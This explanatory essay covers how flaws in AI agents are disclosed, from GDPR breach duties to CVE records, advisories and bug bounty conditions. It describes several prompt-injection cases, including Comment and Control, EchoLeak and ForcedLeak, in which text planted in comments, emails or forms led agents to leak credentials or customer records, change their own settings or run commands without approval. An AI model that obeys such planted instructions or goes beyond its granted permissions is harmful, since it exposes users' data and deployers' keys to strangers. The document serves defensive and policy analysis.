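Suppose an online shop in the EU runs an agent on a vendor's hosted platform, and customers use it in a browser. A researcher suspects that the agent shows customers each other's orders and confirms this by opening one stranger's record, which contains a name, an address and three past orders. The researcher reports the flaw to the shop that evening, with proof, and deletes the copy of the record.

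Reading the record was probably itself a personal-data breach, because the researcher had no authority to see it. If the researcher had used two test accounts and seen only invented data, the shop would have had a flaw but no breach. In a similar example in the European Data Protection Board's Guidelines 9/2022 on the GDPR, a company becomes aware of a breach when a third party reports accidentally receiving a customer's data and provides evidence. The shop's 72 hours to report the breach therefore probably start when it receives the researcher's proof. It is less certain when they start if the researcher's report sits unread in a general inbox, though under the guidelines, companies should have ways of noticing breaches.

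Whether the shop must notify the authority is unsettled. The shop can argue that one address and three orders are unlikely to pose a risk when the person who saw them did so briefly, then reported and deleted them. The board accepts that a trusted recipient can reduce the risk, but its examples are recipients the company already knows, such as a regular supplier. An unknown researcher's promise to delete a copy is weaker assurance. The shop could reasonably record the breach without notifying anyone if the orders were for books, but if they were for HIV medication, it should notify the authority and consider telling the customer.

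The other laws probably require nothing. The agent runs in a browser, so the Cyber Resilience Act does not cover it. Even if the agent ran in an app that the Act covers, the researcher would not be a malicious actor. The researcher's access to the data is also unlikely to count as a severe incident. Article 14 includes incidents merely "capable of" weakening a product's protection of sensitive data, but the preamble ties severe incidents to attacks on the manufacturer's own development, production or maintenance.

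| Duty | Researcher uses only test accounts | Researcher reads one stranger's record | Criminal copies many records |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | None | Shop records the breach and notifies the authority unless risk is unlikely | Shop notifies the authority, and customers if the risk is high |
| Cyber Resilience Act, agent in a browser | None | None | None |
| Cyber Resilience Act, agent that is part of the shop's app | None | Probably none | Shop reports to the national team and ENISA, and informs affected users |
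| NIS2, vendor of medium size or larger | Possibly a warning to customers | Possibly a warning to customers | Vendor probably reports a significant incident |
| AI Act, Article 73 | None | None | None, since the agent is not high-risk |
| California law, if a customer lives there | None | None, given what the record contains | Shop tells customers if the data include a listed item |

After receiving the researcher's report, the shop and the vendor should also search their logs for earlier visitors who used the same flaw. If they find that someone copied records in the spring, the shop has a second breach to assess, and its 72 hours to report that breach start when it is reasonably certain of what happened. If the logs go back only two weeks, the shop cannot tell whether anyone copied records before then. The GDPR does not clearly treat that uncertainty as a breach, and a cautious shop would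 ask its data-protection authority.

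## CVE records and public advisories

Most of these laws concern attacks and leaks, so a company that repairs a flaw before anyone exploits it can usually decide whether to tell its customers. It can publish an advisory, obtain a CVE record, do both or do neither. Several makers of AI agents have done neither, including for flaws that some customers still had to act on.

### What a record does for a defender

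A large company may run thousands of programs, and its staff cannot follow every researcher's blog. Instead, they use a scanner to compare the company's software with published lists of flaws. When an installed version matches a CVE record, the scanner alerts the staff, who add the update to a list of patches to install, usually with the most severe flaws first. The match depends on what the record contains. The CVE Program requires each record to name at least one affected product, describe the flaw and its type or cause, and link to a public source. It recommends listing the fixed versions but does not require it.

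Claude Code, an Anthropic coding agent that programmers install, had a list of websites it could contact without asking the user, and one entry was too broad. An attacker who planted text in something the agent read could use that site to get data out. The public record of the flaw, the CVE Program's *Claude Code* (2026), identifies it as CVE-2026-54316 and lists every version from 0.2.54 until the repair in 2.1.163 as affected. Users with automatic updates already had the repair, according to Wiz's *CVE-2026-54316*, but anyone who updated by hand needed to install it. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* shows that one of the company's products included version 2.1.138, so that product's customers had the flaw even if they had never installed Claude Code themselves.

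Red Hat lists its own fix for the flaw as deferred, even though the flaw has a CVE number. Ratings of its severity also differ. GitHub, which assigned the number, scored the flaw 6.0 (medium), Red Hat scored it 5.3, and the NVD scored it 9.1 (critical). GitHub used a newer version of the scale, but Red Hat and the NVD used the same version. The NVD assumed that the attack was easy, required nothing from the user and let the attacker alter data, while Red Hat assumed that it was difficult, required a user's involvement and only exposed data. A company that patches critical flaws first would fix this one sooner or later depending on which score its scanner displayed.

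### Products, hosted services and one company's settings

CVE numbers were once mainly for software that customers installed. The CVE Program's earlier *CVE Counting Rules* required a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) to check whether a flaw was specific to one site or existed only in an online service. According to TechTarget, companies ran nearly all their software on their own premises when the catalogue began, and CVE entries were meant to help administrators install patches. Customers of a hosted service have no patch to install, so flaws in these services usually went without a number.

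In June 2024, Microsoft announced that it would assign CVE numbers to critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers did not need to act. Google Cloud made a similar promise in November and said it would publish an advisory for each such flaw, according to SecurityWeek. The CVE Program also rewrote its rules that year. A CVE Numbering Authority may no longer decide whether to assign a number based solely on the type of technology, and the current rules mention cloud services and artificial intelligence. If a flaw affects only hosted services, its record must carry the tag "exclusively-hosted-service", meaning that administrators have no copy to update.

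Microsoft has since applied its policy to agents. In 2025 it assigned a CVE number to EchoLeak, a flaw in its hosted office assistant, and opus.pro's *AI Security News* (2026) reports that it has also assigned one to a prompt injection in Copilot Studio. Google Cloud assigned a CVE number to a critical flaw in its coding agent in June 2026, although that agent is a program customers install. The promises cover only critical flaws, so a hosted agent without CVE records may still have had serious flaws.

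The CVE rules go further than the two promises, but mostly as recommendations. A CNA should disclose a flaw and assign it a CVE ID if the flaw could cause significant harm, or if someone other than the vendor needs to act or assess the risk, but the rules don't require this. They also forbid a CNA to assign an ID to a flaw that nobody intends to make public. A vendor that repairs its agent quietly can therefore skip the ID without breaking a binding rule.

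Once a researcher publishes, the vendor loses much of this control. A vendor that is a CNA still gets the first chance to assign a CVE number. If it refuses or doesn't respond within 72 hours, the organisation that supervises it must decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If it is, that organisation must have another CNA assign a number within a further 72 hours. A researcher whose vendor is unwilling or unreachable can also apply to MITRE, which sometimes issues a number before publication. Since August 2026, a CNA has had to let researchers request a number without accepting terms that would prevent publication, or lose its right to the first chance to assign one. This affects vendors that take reports only through a bug bounty with secrecy conditions.

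A flaw in one company's setup usually gets no CVE number. Under the rules, the hotel chain's permission to change prices counts as a customer's choice, because the platform was safe by default. The chain is unlikely to be a CNA, and the vendor's authority normally covers only the vendor's products. A CNA also should not assign numbers to flaws in products that were never publicly available. That probably excludes an agent a company built for its own staff, although the wording is less clear for a chatbot that anyone can use but only the company can install.

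A CVE number would be of little use here anyway, because no other company's scanner could match it to anything and the hotel chain already knows of the flaw from the researcher's report. The disadvantage is that common mistakes go uncounted: fifty hotel chains could grant the same permission and the CVE catalogue would have no record of it. If the vendor noticed the pattern and changed its default settings to address a vulnerability, other CNAs should accept that the vulnerability existed, and it could receive a number.

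### Comment and Control

Many programmers use GitHub to discuss and approve code changes. Its Actions service runs tasks automatically, for example when someone proposes a change, and some projects use it to run AI agents that review proposals or sort bug reports. These agents often have access to credentials, such as keys to the project's code or to a paid AI model, and they read text that strangers write. Prompt injections in this text made agents from three companies reveal the credentials. The security engineer Aonan Guan named these attacks "Comment and Control".

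Guan reported the first flaw in October 2025, in Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, an agent that checks proposed changes for security problems. *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked whether the method could also reach more sensitive data, and Guan showed that it could. In November Anthropic raised the flaw's severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 and paid $100. It also blocked one of the agent's tools and revised its documentation, which now tells projects to use the agent only on proposed changes they trust.

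Guan then worked with researchers at Johns Hopkins University to test two more agents. Google accepted the report about its Gemini CLI Action and paid $1,337. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, first closed the report about its Copilot Agent as a known issue that it could not reproduce. The reply, which Guan (2026) recounts in *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*, used the product's own code to show that GitHub had built protections against this kind of leak. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500 in March 2026.

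Guan published the findings on 15 April 2026. None of the three companies had issued a CVE number or a public advisory by then.

| Agent | Bounty | What the company changed | Its stated position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review (Anthropic) | $100 | Blocked one tool and revised the documentation | The agent "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection" |
| Gemini CLI Action (Google) | $1,337 | Added protective wording to the agent's instructions | Accepted the report; no stated reason for publishing nothing |
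| Copilot Agent (GitHub) | $500 | Said it was exploring further restrictions | A "previously identified architectural limitation" |

These positions explain how the companies classified the reports, but not why they told no one. None of them answered Lyons's questions.

Anthropic's position has some merit as advice to users. If a manufacturer clearly states that a tool is unsafe with text from strangers, a project that uses it that way takes on some of the risk. The CVE rules also let a CNA decide that a well-documented and widely known default is not a vulnerability. But Anthropic had rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10, and it revised the advice after receiving the report, so projects that had already set up the agent had no reason to read the documentation again.

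GitHub's answer is weaker as a reason for not giving the flaw a CVE number. The CVE rules make no exception for limitations the vendor already knew about, and they recommend a number whether or not a fix exists. GitHub had less need than the other two to notify its customers, because Copilot Agent runs on GitHub's own computers and no customer has an old copy to replace. But with a notice, customers could have searched earlier tasks for planted text and replaced any keys that might have leaked.

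The lack of a notice did the most harm to users who had set their projects to keep using one release of Anthropic's or Google's agent. Pinning a version this way is a common precaution against updates that break something. Guan told Lyons that some users were certainly on vulnerable versions and might never find out. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* adds that scanners would not flag the old versions without a CVE number, and security teams would have nothing to track without an advisory.

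Nobody has published a count of these users. By default, GitHub withholds a project's credentials from tasks that run on pull requests from forks, so only projects that had loosened this setting were vulnerable to that form of the attack. The changes were also incomplete. In SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Guan said that Google had left its agent's tools unchanged and that the attack on Anthropic's agent still worked in principle, though Guan had not fully tried to bypass the new restriction. An advisory with only upgrade instructions would therefore have given users too much confidence, because they also needed to reduce what the agent could do.

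### Agent flaws that did get a number

Nine days after Guan's publication, Google was much more open about another flaw in its coding agent, Gemini CLI. Pillar Security had reported the flaw on 16 April, according to Hackread's *Google Fixes CVSS 10 Gemini CLI Vulnerability Enabling GitHub Issue-Based RCE*, and Google released a patch and an advisory by 24 April. The advisory, listed in a public database as OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), rates the flaw 10.0 and tells users who had pinned a version to upgrade and check their settings. Google could hardly have released the patch without an explanation, because it could stop customers' automated tasks from working.

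The UAE Cyber Security Council then passed on the warning, citing Google's advisory and telling companies to upgrade immediately and inform their subsidiaries and partners. The CVE number, CVE-2026-12537, did not appear until 24 June, two months after the advisory. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), an entry in a Spanish national catalogue, could then list the affected products in a standard format that scanners recognise.

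The CVE record also covers less than Google's advisory, which describes two weaknesses. Gemini CLI automatically trusted settings in a project's folder, and in one mode it ignored the user's list of permitted commands, which could let a prompt injection run an attacker's code. The CVE Program's record, *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026), describes only an attack through a settings file. It links to the advisory but does not mention prompt injection.

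Vendors still treat comparable flaws differently. In August 2026, researchers presented attacks on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at the Black Hat security conference. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* lists patches and CVE-2026-54316 for Anthropic. For Google, it lists a severity score of 10.0 and a change to default trust. For OpenAI, it lists stricter settings and a new documentation note, but no CVE number.

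Three flaws in business platforms from 2025 show when a CVE number is most useful. Aim Security found EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a company's emails and documents. A planted email could make the assistant leak internal data without anyone clicking a link. Noma Security found ForcedLeak in Agentforce, a Salesforce platform for building customer-service and sales agents. Text that a stranger entered in a website's contact form could later make an agent send customer records to an outside address. The third flaw was an ordinary fault in how ServiceNow, which makes software for running offices, checked users' identities. AppOmni found that an outsider who knew an employee's email address could impersonate that employee and use the company's agents with the employee's permissions.

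| Flaw | Repair | Number | Notice to deployers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (Microsoft) | Microsoft repaired its own service | CVE-2025-32711 | Public CVE entry in June 2025, after the repair; no action needed |
| ForcedLeak (Salesforce) | Salesforce limited agents to trusted web addresses from 8 September 2025 | None | Salesforce announced the limit; Noma published the flaw on 25 September |
| Impersonation flaw (ServiceNow) | ServiceNow updated most copies it hosts on 30 October 2025; other customers had to install the patch | CVE-2025-12420 | Patches for customers and partners first; public disclosure in January 2026 |

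The CVE number mattered most for ServiceNow, because customers who ran their own copies could check their versions against it. It came about ten weeks after ServiceNow fixed its hosted version. The delay gave these customers time to patch before the details were public, but any who had missed ServiceNow's first notice had no public record to alert them until then.

Microsoft's customers had nothing to install after EchoLeak, but the CVE record was still useful. They could learn from it that the assistant had once been able to leak their data, and they could cite its identifier when they questioned Microsoft. Salesforce's customers needed a record at least as much. Limiting the agent to trusted addresses blocked the route for leaking data, but customers also had reason to search old form submissions for planted text. They would not have known to do this from an announcement about trusted addresses,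 so they depended on Noma's article.

### Flowise and the limits of a number

Attackers can still exploit a flaw months after a CVE record is published, even when a patch is available. In September 2025, the developers of Flowise, an open-source tool for building AI agents, disclosed CVE-2025-59528, a flaw with the maximum severity score of 10.0 that let an attacker run code on the computer hosting the tool. A patched version was available. In April 2026, the security company VulnCheck reported that attackers were exploiting the flaw, and thousands of copies of Flowise were still reachable from the internet.

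Some of those copies may have had the patch, so the count may overstate how many were vulnerable. Even so, attackers evidently thought the flaw worth trying seven months after its disclosure. A CVE record helps a company that has a list of its software, a scanner and someone who acts on the alerts. An employee who set up Flowise for a trial and forgot about it has none of these. Automatic updates or a direct warning from the hosting company would probably help such deployers more than a CVE record.

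The Flowise case is weak evidence for fixing flaws silently, though. The public record described the flaw to attackers, but also to every deployer that patched in time, and those deployers would have had less reason to hurry without it. Even with no record, researchers could have found the flaw by studying the patch.

### Whether to number prompt injection

Vendors have already assigned CVE identifiers to some prompt injections, but which ones should receive them is still an open question. *The Summer of Johann*, Willison's round-up of agent flaws from August 2025, includes CVE-2025-53773, in which planted text could make GitHub Copilot change its own settings and then run commands without approval.

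One argument against giving these flaws CVE numbers concerns scanner alerts, which are supposed to disappear once a company installs the fixed version. If every version of an agent can obey some planted text, the alert never clears and staff learn to ignore it. Attackers can also reword an instruction endlessly, and numbering each wording would fill the catalogue with entries about the same weakness. The CVE rules partly reflect this in their exception for imperfect filters.

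The CVE catalogue is already under strain. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counted about 1,300 high- and critical-severity records from notable organisations in June 2026, roughly three and a half times the highest monthly count before Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, reports that the software company JFrog examined 55 CVEs from one source and found that 54 described flaws AI had fabricated. These fakes had still reached the US government's database. They are a reason to check reports of every kind of flaw, not only those in AI agents, before assigning CVE numbers. Guan's reports would have passed such a check, since all three companies confirmed them.

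The argument for assigning CVE numbers to flaws in AI agents is based on the outcome. As The Next Web points out, a thief can use a stolen key however it leaked. Under the existing CVE rules, CNAs should not refuse a number merely because a flaw involves AI, and should assign one when they are unsure. The Next Web's claim that no established framework exists for disclosing flaws in AI agents is therefore only partly true.

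The rules also answer the objection about endless wordings, because CNAs should give separate numbers to flaws that a vendor can fix independently. If removing one permission would stop a hundred different planted instructions, those instructions are a hundred ways of exploiting one vulnerability. Another rule covers products that share a danger because they use the same technology. If the technology can be used safely, each product that uses it unsafely gets its own number. If it can't, one number covers them all. The first case fits language models reasonably well, because a vendor can limit what an agent does after reading a stranger's text, even though it cannot make the model immune to planted instructions.

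The record for CVE-2026-54316 follows this approach. It attributes the flaw to an overly permissive list of websites and mentions planted text only as the means of exploiting it. That gave Anthropic a specific defect to fix and gave users a version to install. Claude Code Security Review could have had a similar record, with the flaw described as giving the agent more tools than a review requires. Such a CVE number would imply only that the next version no longer has that defect, not that it resists prompt injection. If the fix is incomplete, the rules allow a CNA to issue a new number or keep using the old one.

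If an agent has a general tendency to obey planted text, but no identifiable excess permission or broken safeguard, the tendency is better described in the product's documentation than in the CVE catalogue. Deployers can then read about it before deciding what the agent may access.

### Silent fixes and the alternatives to a number

A vendor's best argument for fixing a vulnerability silently is that a notice can help attackers while giving customers nothing to do. The argument is strongest when the vendor hosts the agent, has fully fixed it, and finds no earlier misuse in its logs. It also has some merit after a partial fix, because attackers can learn from an advisory about a weakness they may still be able to exploit by rewording their attack.

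Neither argument fits Comment and Control well. Some users had to change versions or settings, and Anthropic's public documentation already stated that its agent was not hardened against prompt injection. A short advisory could have named the affected versions and the safer settings without revealing any of the text Guan used. Microsoft later found that another Anthropic product, the Claude Code GitHub Action, could also expose credentials when it processed untrusted text. A clear warning about the first agent would have given deployers a reason to check the second.

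A vendor's silence about a fault also interferes with deployers' legal duties. Suppose the platform vendor in the hotel example repairs the fault that mixed up guests' conversations and tells nobody. The hotel chain has no reason to search its own records for a leak, and the GDPR's 72-hour period for reporting one may never start. If the vendor doesn't check its logs, it may not know of a breach to report to the chain.

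A vendor's advisory is the quickest alternative to a CVE record. The vendor can publish it without outside approval and use it to explain settings that a version number cannot express. Google's April advisory had its own identifier and a machine-readable list of affected versions, so a scanner that reads the OSV database could detect the flaw two months before it had a CVE number. However, many scanners and patching rules still rely on CVE numbers, and a notice on a vendor's website reaches only the people who look there. Changes to documentation are the weakest form of notice, because existing users rarely learn from them that anything has happened.

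Unlike the CVE catalogue, AI incident databases collect events that have caused harm, and readers can use them to see which kinds of failure recur across companies. They contain little about flaws that researchers reported before anyone exploited them, and the press reports they rely on seldom include the version numbers that a scanner needs. They are more useful for cases the CVE catalogue excludes, such as a shop's agent misstating the refund rules.

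In August 2026, NIST, which runs the NVD, asked for ideas on modernising it. In response, *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* (Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek) proposed four structural changes to the CVE system. The US government has also announced Gold Eagle, a programme that uses AI to help coordinate work on vulnerabilities. Experts quoted in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the programme's promises were overblown but expected it could help companies decide what to patch first.

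For a hosted agent, a direct message to customers is often better than any public list because the vendor can tell each customer which dates to check and which permissions to reduce. But the message does not reach the guests or patients whose records the agent held, and outsiders cannot see whether the vendor sent it to every customer. A CVE record with the hosted-service tag, published after the repair, would give both groups a public notice with little extra work.

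## Bug bounties and their conditions

A company can also keep a flaw out of public view by making silence a condition of payment. Under a bug bounty, the researcher gets a chance of payment, permission to test certain products and usually a promise of no legal action. In return, the company gets the report and often some control over publication. The researcher accepts these terms before the company decides whether the report qualifies, so they may have to stay silent even if the company doesn't pay them.

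### What five companies pay for

OpenAI runs two bounties that pay very different amounts. Its security bounty covers conventional flaws, such as a missing access check. It can now pay $30,000 before bonuses for a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT, and $100,000 for an exceptional one, or $172,000 with bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). When the programme opened in 2023, the maximum was $20,000, and most early rewards were between $200 and $300 (Fortune, 2023).

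OpenAI's safety bounty, opened in March 2026, covers prompt injection and pays up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek. To qualify, the planted text must make another person's agent leak sensitive data or do something harmful at least 50% of the time. OpenAI staff may move a report between the two programmes, so a prompt injection that exposes an ordinary access flaw could earn the higher rate.

The 50% rule spares OpenAI's staff from chasing results they cannot reproduce, but it is a poor measure of danger. An attack that works 30% of the time doesn't qualify, yet an attacker who tries it on ten customers has a 97% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7^10), if the attempts are independent. Luck also affects borderline reports. If an attack works half the time and staff try it ten times, they have about a 38% chance of seeing fewer than five successes.

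Google opened a separate bounty for its AI products in October 2025, with a top reward of $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses. Since April 2025, Microsoft has offered up to $30,000 for AI flaws in a group of business products that includes Copilot Studio. The table lists the five companies' terms and gives an actual payment where that is more informative than a range.

| Company | Agent flaws it accepts | What it excludes | Payment |
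|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Planted text that reliably hijacks another person's agent; access flaws | Jailbreaks | Up to $7,500 for safety flaws; up to $100,000 before bonuses for security flaws |
| Anthropic | Flaws in its infrastructure and code | Jailbreaks, harmful content and invented facts, which have a separate email address | $100 for the flaw in Claude Code Security Review |
| Google | Attacks that make an AI product leak a victim's data or act against the victim | Jailbreaks | Up to $20,000 before bonuses at the launch in 2025 |
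| Microsoft | Prompt injection that affects someone other than the attacker | Extraction of the system prompt | $8,000 for Zenity's report on Copilot Studio |
| GitHub | Ways around a security control that don't depend on the victim trusting malicious content | Prompt injection through content the user chose to give an AI tool | $250 to $10,000, or $1,000 to more than $30,000 for invited researchers |

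All five programs have different rules on which prompt injection reports qualify. For example, text planted in a document could make an assistant leak a user's files when the user asks for a summary. OpenAI would pay for a report of this attack if it worked often enough. GitHub lists such cases under "shared responsibility", reasoning that the user decided to trust the content.

GitHub's rule makes sense for code that a programmer downloads and runs, because programmers know that running a stranger's code is dangerous. It makes less sense for an assistant whose purpose is to read things the user hasn't read yet. The rule also gives little guidance on agents that start automatically when a stranger submits something, since no user has then decided to trust the text.

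### Whether OpenAI forbids publication

News reports from 2023 disagree about how far OpenAI's bug bounty restricted publication. According to TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd*, the programme forbade researchers to disclose the flaws they submitted. SiliconANGLE (2023) describes a narrower rule, under which details stayed confidential until OpenAI's security team authorised their release, which it aimed to do within 90 days. Under that rule, researchers could expect to publish eventually, but had no right to do so if the team did not respond.

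OpenAI's later policy on CVE numbers does not permanently ban researchers from publishing. OpenAI (2025) asks them not to publicise a flaw while it works on a fix, and promises to agree a disclosure timeline with them once it has a fix or a "sufficient mitigation". However, the policy sets no deadline for disclosure, and OpenAI decides what counts as sufficient mitigation. The bounty also has its own rules, so a researcher who wants both the money and a publication date should get the date in writing.

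OpenAI generally does not reserve CVE numbers for flaws on its own servers. If it fixes a hosted agent and publishes nothing, the researcher's article may be the only public account of the flaw.

OpenAI gives itself more freedom to publish than it gives outside researchers. When it finds a flaw in someone else's software, it may publish without the vendor's consent if the vendor fails to act diligently, but its CVE policy has no matching exception for outside researchers. Anthropic's terms are similarly uneven. It supports researchers' right to publish, but only after it has given written confirmation, while from January 2027 the vendors to which it reports flaws will have a deadline of 30 or 45 days.

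Researchers have been able to publish flaws in companies' AI agents after accepting bounties for them. Zenity published its work on Copilot Studio after collecting Microsoft's bounty, and Guan published "Comment and Control" after Anthropic, Google and GitHub had paid. Because both waited until they had been paid, these cases don't show what a company would do if someone published first.

OpenAI requires full secrecy in some private campaigns. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that could make the model answer all ten of the program's biological and chemical safety questions. Participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their findings and communications. This secrecy is easy to defend because a working prompt could help someone do serious harm, and no deployer needs to read it to change a setting.

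### The argument against secrecy clauses

The objection to secrecy clauses in ordinary bounties has four steps:

1. A company has less reason to hurry than its users do, because most of the harm from a flaw falls on them.
2. The researcher's only lever is the threat to publish on a set date.
3. A secrecy clause removes that lever.
4. The company can therefore repair the flaw slowly, or not at all, without paying a price.

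Google Project Zero's experience before it set deadlines supports the claim that companies delay repairs, and the study by Arora and colleagues supports the claim that publication speeds them up.

Besides setting a deadline for publication, a researcher can press a vendor by contacting a coordinator or one of the vendor's large customers, as Carroll and Curry did when they wrote to McDonald's as well as Paradox.ai. But a strict nondisclosure clause may forbid those conversations too, because it covers disclosure to anyone outside the company.

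The wording of a confidentiality clause determines whether a researcher can still use a publication deadline to press the company for a fix. If the clause requires silence for 90 days, the deadline remains. If it requires silence until the flaw is fixed, there is no deadline, but the researcher can eventually publish. If it requires silence until the company agrees to publication, the company decides both whether and when the researcher can publish. Anthropic's terms come close to this last kind.

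A company that is slow to fix a flaw still risks an attacker or another researcher finding it, but if few people examine the agent, that risk may be too small to worry the company. The argument is therefore sound against open-ended clauses, particularly for obscure agents, but has little force against clauses with a fixed end.

Katie Moussouris, whose company Luta Security advises on disclosure programmes, made two further objections in 2023. She told TechTarget that the best researchers refuse to sign such agreements "in exchange for pay that isn't guaranteed at all", so a company with a secrecy clause may lose the reports it most needs. She also argued that the public should hear about flaws a company decides not to fix. This second objection is harder to answer, because a company that has rejected a report as out of scope is not working on a repair that secrecy could protect.

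### Two replies

Defenders of secrecy clauses reply that bounties are optional. A researcher who dislikes the terms can report the flaw outside the bounty programme, set a deadline and publish. The CVE Program's rules now make this easier by requiring organisations that assign CVE numbers to let researchers request one without accepting a ban on publication.

The reply works only if the company also accepts reports outside its bounty programme. Anthropic had an unpaid disclosure programme on HackerOne, with the platform's "gold standard" safe harbour, until it closed the programme in May and directed all reports to the bounty or to a direct submission form (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI accepts encrypted reports of security incidents but states that senders must share the information "unconditionally". The page doesn't explain the word, which may only rule out demands for payment, but a cautious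 researcher could read it as ruling out a deadline as well.

Researchers who decline a bounty may also lose its safe harbour, the company's promise not to take legal action against them. The company's permission to test the agent may cover only people who follow the bounty's rules. Researchers must usually decide whether to accept those rules before sending the report, without knowing how fast the company will act. A company could avoid this problem by offering the same safe harbour to everyone who reports in good faith and requiring secrecy only from those who accept payment.

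The other reply is that secrecy protects users until a flaw is fully repaired. OpenAI gives this reason in its CVE policy, and for most flaws it justifies a few weeks of secrecy. It is much weaker for prompt injection, which may never be fully repaired, so a duty to stay silent until then might never end. OpenAI's phrase "sufficient mitigation" avoids that problem if the company applies it generously.

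A clause could satisfy both sides by treating the attack text separately from the rest of the report. The researcher would keep the text secret for as long as the company likes, but could publish the rest once a mitigation is in place or after a fixed number of days, whichever comes first.

### Reports written with AI

In 2026, AI tools let far more people produce reports, which was a more immediate problem for bounty programmes than secrecy. GitHub describes a sharp rise in submissions with no working demonstration or with attacks that turn out not to work when checked. It adds that some programmes have shut down entirely. The maintainers of curl, for example, stopped paying for reports at the end of January.

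GitHub kept its bounty but split it into a public programme, which pays a fixed sum for each level of severity, and a permanent programme for invited researchers, which pays three to four times as much (GitHub, 2026). The new rates apply to reports made from 27 July 2026.

| Severity | Public programme | Invited researchers | Findings needed for an invitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 | Seven |
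| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 | Four |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 | Two |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more | One |

GitHub's public rates are at most half of the old ones. A critical flaw previously earned $20,000 to more than $30,000, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). GitHub also limits newcomers to four submissions until they reach a minimum Signal, a HackerOne score based on how a researcher's earlier reports turned out. Minor reports that lead to a small improvement now earn branded merchandise instead of money.

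GitHub accepts the use of AI but asks researchers to check whatever their tools produce and to show that an attack works. This is a fair demand, and four submissions are enough for a newcomer with one real finding. It is harder to justify paying a newcomer at least $20,000 less than an invited researcher for a first critical flaw, since the flaw is just as dangerous to GitHub's users. This may affect specialists in AI agents most, because they often test many companies' products in turn and have no long record with any of them.

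The submission limit may also discourage reports whose eligibility is unclear. GitHub warns that a report in an ineligible category can lower the sender's Signal. A newcomer who has found a prompt injection near the edge of "shared responsibility" might reasonably use one of the four submissions for a more clearly eligible finding instead.

OpenAI raised its rewards instead. Pogorelec reports that the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average in November. But OpenAI too moved money towards proven work, with a multiple of the base reward for reports that include a reliable demonstration and a five-level loyalty scheme that pays regular contributors more. Its engineers also use its models to find flaws, which leaves less reason to pay outsiders for the easy ones.

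HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, expects that pattern to spread. In an interview, *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026), she said that payouts to researchers rose 26% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, but that it would become harder to earn money from routine findings. The number of programmes that accept reports on AI products doubled in two years, and valid reports of AI vulnerabilities rose 222%. If both figures cover the same period, valid reports per programme rose by about 60%, so much of the increase came from new programmes. HackerOne makes money from bounties and has an interest in describing them as healthy, but its count of valid reports still helps correct the impression that AI has produced only rubbish.

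Sprague thinks people are still better than AI at finding flaws that depend on how a business works, such as a refund process that someone can abuse. In HackerOne's survey, 72% of researchers named such flaws as their fastest-growing category. Many weaknesses in deployed agents are flaws of this kind. For example, a tool can detect that a booking agent can change prices, but somebody has to know that guests should never be able to get it to do so.

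Demanding proof causes a particular problem when an agent holds customers' records. The most convincing evidence of a leak is a real customer's data, and reading it may be a personal-data breach that the company has to assess. A programme can avoid this by accepting evidence from two test accounts. A deployer that asks for "real impact" without providing such accounts encourages researchers to access its customers' data.

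### Flaws that no programme covers

Companies that make AI products offer most of the bounty money, but companies that use those products make many of the mistakes. The few consumer companies in Piao and colleagues' sample differ in how they treat AI reports. Priceline considers them case by case, while Skroutz excludes its chatbot. A researcher who finds the same leak in both companies' chatbots might therefore be paid only by Priceline.

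A flaw can fall outside every bug bounty even when all the companies involved run one. Suppose a guest of the hotel chain plants instructions to the agent in a booking's "special requests" box, and the agent lowers the room rate. The model provider classes the model's obedience as a model-safety issue, which its bounty excludes. The platform vendor says the chain made the mistake, because new agents cannot change prices by default. The chain's bounty covers its website but excludes the agent because an outside company supplies it.

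Each exclusion is defensible by itself. The provider cannot fix the general weakness, the vendor cannot set its customers' permissions, and the chain cannot repair the vendor's code. Together, the exclusions leave the researcher with a real flaw that no company has promised to read about. The chain's exclusion is the least reasonable, because only the chain can withdraw the permission.

Tool servers create a similar gap. OpenAI accepts reports about connections between its products and outside services, including MCP connections, but requires testers to comply with the terms of any third party involved. This is reasonable because OpenAI cannot authorize testing of another company's computers. But if that company's terms forbid security testing, a flaw may qualify for a bounty from OpenAI even though the researcher has no permitted way to demonstrate it.

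Vendors could accept reports about agents that their customers have built and forward them to those customers. Vendors know who the customers are, and a customer is more likely to read a message from a supplier than from a stranger. A vendor could also provide a test copy of a typical agent with invented records, so researchers would not need to experiment on a live one.

Deployers can receive vulnerability reports without offering a bounty. GitHub has a dedicated security team and still struggled with the number of reports, so a hotel chain or a clinic that offered cash might receive hundreds it could not assess. Publishing an address, confirming that the chatbot is in scope and having someone read the messages would cost little. Researchers who want money will go elsewhere, but Carroll and Curry mainly needed somewhere to send their report about McHire.

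## Legal risk for the researcher

A researcher who declines a bounty, or finds none that covers the agent, cannot rely on a company's promise not to take legal action. Anti-hacking laws punish people who access computers without permission, and most were written long before people could ask a computer for data in ordinary English. Lawyers disagree about whether a visitor breaks the law by asking a shop's agent for a stranger's order and being shown it.

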